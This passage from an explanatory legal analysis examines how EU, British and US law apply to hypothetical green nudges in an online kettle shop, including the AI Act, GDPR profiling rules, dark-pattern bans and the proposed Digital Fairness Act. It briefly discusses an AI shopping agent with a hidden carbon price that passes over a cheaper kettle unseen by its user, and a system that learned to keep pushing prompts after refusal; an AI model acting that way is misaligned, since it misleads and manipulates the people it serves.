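Design C does this with its extra euro. The supplement looks like an extra payment because the buyer could have had standard delivery for a euro less, though the shop might argue that delivery is part of the main contract, since every kettle has to reach its buyer. A conspicuous box doesn't solve the problem, because Article 22 requires the buyer to do something to accept the charge.

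The managers can comply in two simple ways. They can charge the same for both kinds of delivery and keep the greener one preselected, since Article 22 doesn't restrict defaults that cost nothing extra. Or they can leave both boxes empty and make buyers choose, which worked almost as well as preselection in the experiment by Michels and colleagues.

Since 2008, EU law has also required sellers of air tickets to offer optional extras on an opt-in basis, so an airline can't preselect a paid carbon offset. Article 22 applies less clearly to green electricity. When a supplier makes a costlier renewable tariff its standard product, customers pay more for the main service, not for an extra.

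### Platforms and personal data

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The ban has two large gaps. It covers only platforms, such as marketplaces that host other sellers' listings, so it doesn't apply to a shop that sells only its own stock. It also excludes practices covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or data-protection law, and most steering of purchases falls under one or the other.

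The act's transparency rules are more useful here. A marketplace that ranks products partly by emissions must explain the main parameters of its recommender system in its terms and conditions. The largest platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers profiling by any shop. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for example to predict whether a visitor tends to copy other people. The shop needs a legal basis for this, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the visitor's own interests don't override. It must also tell visitors what it uses their data for. If the shop relies on consent, a pre-ticked box does not count, as the Court of Justice confirmed in its 2019 *Planet49* ruling on cookies.

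Visitors can object at any time to profiling for direct marketing, and the shop must then stop. This right would probably cover a sentence that promotes kettles to people who have bought children's cups. The GDPR's restrictions on fully automated decisions are less relevant because they concern decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

Personalising green nudges may also breach the GDPR, which gives special protection to data that reveal political opinions or philosophical beliefs. The Court of Justice has held that this protection can cover sensitive facts inferred from ordinary data. If a shop identifies some visitors as climate sceptics and switches off its climate messages for them, even out of respect for their values, it has arguably inferred their political opinions, for which it would normally need their explicit consent.

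### The four designs under current EU law

The table assumes that the invented shop sells only its own goods to EU consumers, so the ban on deceptive platform interfaces doesn't apply.

| Design | AI Act's manipulation ban | Consumer and data-protection law | How the shop can comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: emissions figure | Outside it | Lawful if accurate and supported by evidence | Explain the method and keep the data current |
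| B: green badge | Outside it, since no significant harm is likely | Probably prohibited as a self-awarded label | Use a certified label or state the comparison in words |
| C: preselected delivery | Outside it, since the harm is tiny and a fixed tick isn't AI | The buyer can probably reclaim the euro | Charge the same for both options or preselect neither |
| D: with sales records | Outside it, since no significant harm is likely | Lawful if not misleading, but targeting needs a legal basis | Keep the records and stop profiling anyone who objects |
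| D: with no data | Deceptive, but unlikely to cause significant harm | Prohibited as misleading | Withdraw the sentence |

Designs B and C fare worse here than under most philosophical definitions of manipulation, while the AI Act affects none of the designs.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a law that would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. According to the Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would keep the directive's substance, including its list of banned practices, and add rules on manipulative interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalisation. As a regulation, it would apply directly in every member state.

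The Digital Fairness Act is not yet law. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only twelve months after the act enters into force. If the two institutions agreed at the end of 2027, traders would have until about the end of 2028 to comply.

Article 10 would close the gaps in the Digital Services Act by banning every trader from using deceptive or manipulative interfaces. It would also ban ten specific deceptive designs, commonly called "dark patterns". These include creating an impression of scarcity, presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, and making the highlighted option look like the only one (Dolejš, *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*), as well as repeatedly trying to make people reverse a decision (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026,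 *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*).

Under these rules, a shop could still preselect free greener delivery, at least if both options were easy to see. It could not label the alternative "No thanks, I don't care about the planet". A system that kept sending green prompts after a customer refused would probably also break the rules, even if it had learned without being programmed to do so that the prompts increase sales at night.

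The proposal is less clear about tired or distressed shoppers. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome its recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as from age or disability. But a circumstance must be "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", as quoted by the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, so ordinary late-night tiredness might not qualify. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that exhaustion and loneliness can affect how people respond to commercial pressure, and that companies can infer such weaknesses from behaviour.

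The Commission also considered a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities. The ban was part of the preferred option in the impact assessment, but the article on personalised advertising covers only minors and sensitive personal data.

The proposal includes rules for AI agents that conclude contracts. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), consumers would have to decide when first using an agent whether to confirm every contract, only some (such as those above a chosen price) or none. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest involving the merchant, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation whatever the consumer chose.

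These rules would stop a provider from secretly taking commission to recommend one brand of "green" kettle. They might miss an agent whose maker has given it a hidden carbon price out of sincere concern for the climate, since the maker earns nothing from the merchant. A user who confirmed every purchase would see the price of the chosen kettle, but not that the agent had passed over a cheaper one. The general ban on misleading omissions could still apply.

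### British and American law

British law resembles the older EU rules. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose rules on unfair commercial practices took effect in April 2025, bans misleading and aggressive practices. The Competition and Markets Authority can decide cases itself and impose fines of up to 10% of global turnover. British buyers can also reclaim extra payments that were included by default unless they opted out, so design C has the same problem in Britain as in the EU.

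The EU's new ban on self-awarded sustainability labels does not apply in Great Britain. A shop there can use design B if the badge is accurate and the shop explains the comparison well enough not to mislead. Britain has so far relied mainly on existing law to regulate AI agents. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement by four British regulators, sets out how current rules apply to personal agents.

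In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decision. Design D with no data would be deceptive by this standard. In its Green Guides on environmental marketing, the commission also warns against unqualified claims such as "eco-friendly" because few companies can support everything such words imply.

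American law treats a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The Federal Trade Commission can count a small harm to many people as substantial, whereas the AI Act doesn't add up small losses in this way. But a shop could argue that buyers can easily avoid design C's charge by unticking a visible box. The outcome would depend on how many buyers notice the box.

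### Laws that create green choice architecture

Governments also require some green nudges. EU law requires online shops to show the A-to-G energy label beside products such as refrigerators and washing machines. It also requires dishwashers with automatic programme selection to start on the eco programme unless the user picks another.

New York City's 2023 "Skip the Stuff" law allows restaurants and delivery apps to supply plastic cutlery, napkins and sachets of sauce with takeaway food only when the customer asks. Alibaba's delivery app gives its users much the same choice, with no cutlery by default, but the New York law binds every app in the city. A company that worries about annoying its customers therefore won't lose them to a rival that still includes cutlery automatically.

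These defaults avoid most of the objections to design C. They cost consumers nothing extra, and anyone who wants a fork or a faster wash can still have one. Elected representatives adopted them openly, so people who dislike them can campaign to repeal them.

The EU's Flight Emissions Label is voluntary, but an airline that advertises the environmental performance of flights covered by the scheme must use the EU's method. The label gives each flight's estimated emissions per passenger and per passenger-kilometre. The per-passenger figure can help travellers choosing between destinations, while the per-kilometre figure can make a long flight look clean. The Commission has until July 2027 to assess whether the label should become mandatory.

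The OECD's *Good Practice Principles for Ethical Behavioural Science in Public Policy* (2022) give officials who design nudges ethical questions to consider throughout a project. The principles are voluntary and written for governments, so a private shop could follow them but has no duty to.

### Where law and philosophy diverge

DesRoches and colleagues would let a large enough environmental benefit outweigh the wrong done to the person steered. EU consumer law has no such exception. A false claim is illegal even if it sells 100,000 efficient kettles, and a company must refund a preselected charge even if its manager sincerely wants to protect the climate. When judging whether a practice is unfair, US law counts only benefits to consumers or competition, and it doesn't weigh benefits at all when judging deception.

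A good purpose can justify a law. New York's council may decide that reducing plastic waste is worth making customers ask for a fork, and impose that default on everyone. A shop with the same aim may set this default for its own customers, but its aim doesn't entitle it to mislead them.

The AI Act's ban on manipulation requires harm, but none of the five definitions discussed earlier does, so a system can fit all five and still fall outside the ban. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive usually requires only that a practice be likely to change someone's decision. The GDPR requires neither, so a shop that profiles visitors without a legal basis breaks the law even if none of them buys anything.

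The attitude that Klenk considers essential to manipulation also makes little difference in law. Managers who show the plain emissions figure only because it sells the most kettles are manipulators by his definition, but EU law allows this as long as they can prove the figure is accurate.

In other respects the law is stricter. The EU now bans green badges that shops award to themselves, even when the badges are fair, well explained and not manipulative. This rule prohibits some honest badges along with the misleading ones, but regulators only need to check whether the shop has a certificate, rather than study how each badge affects shoppers.
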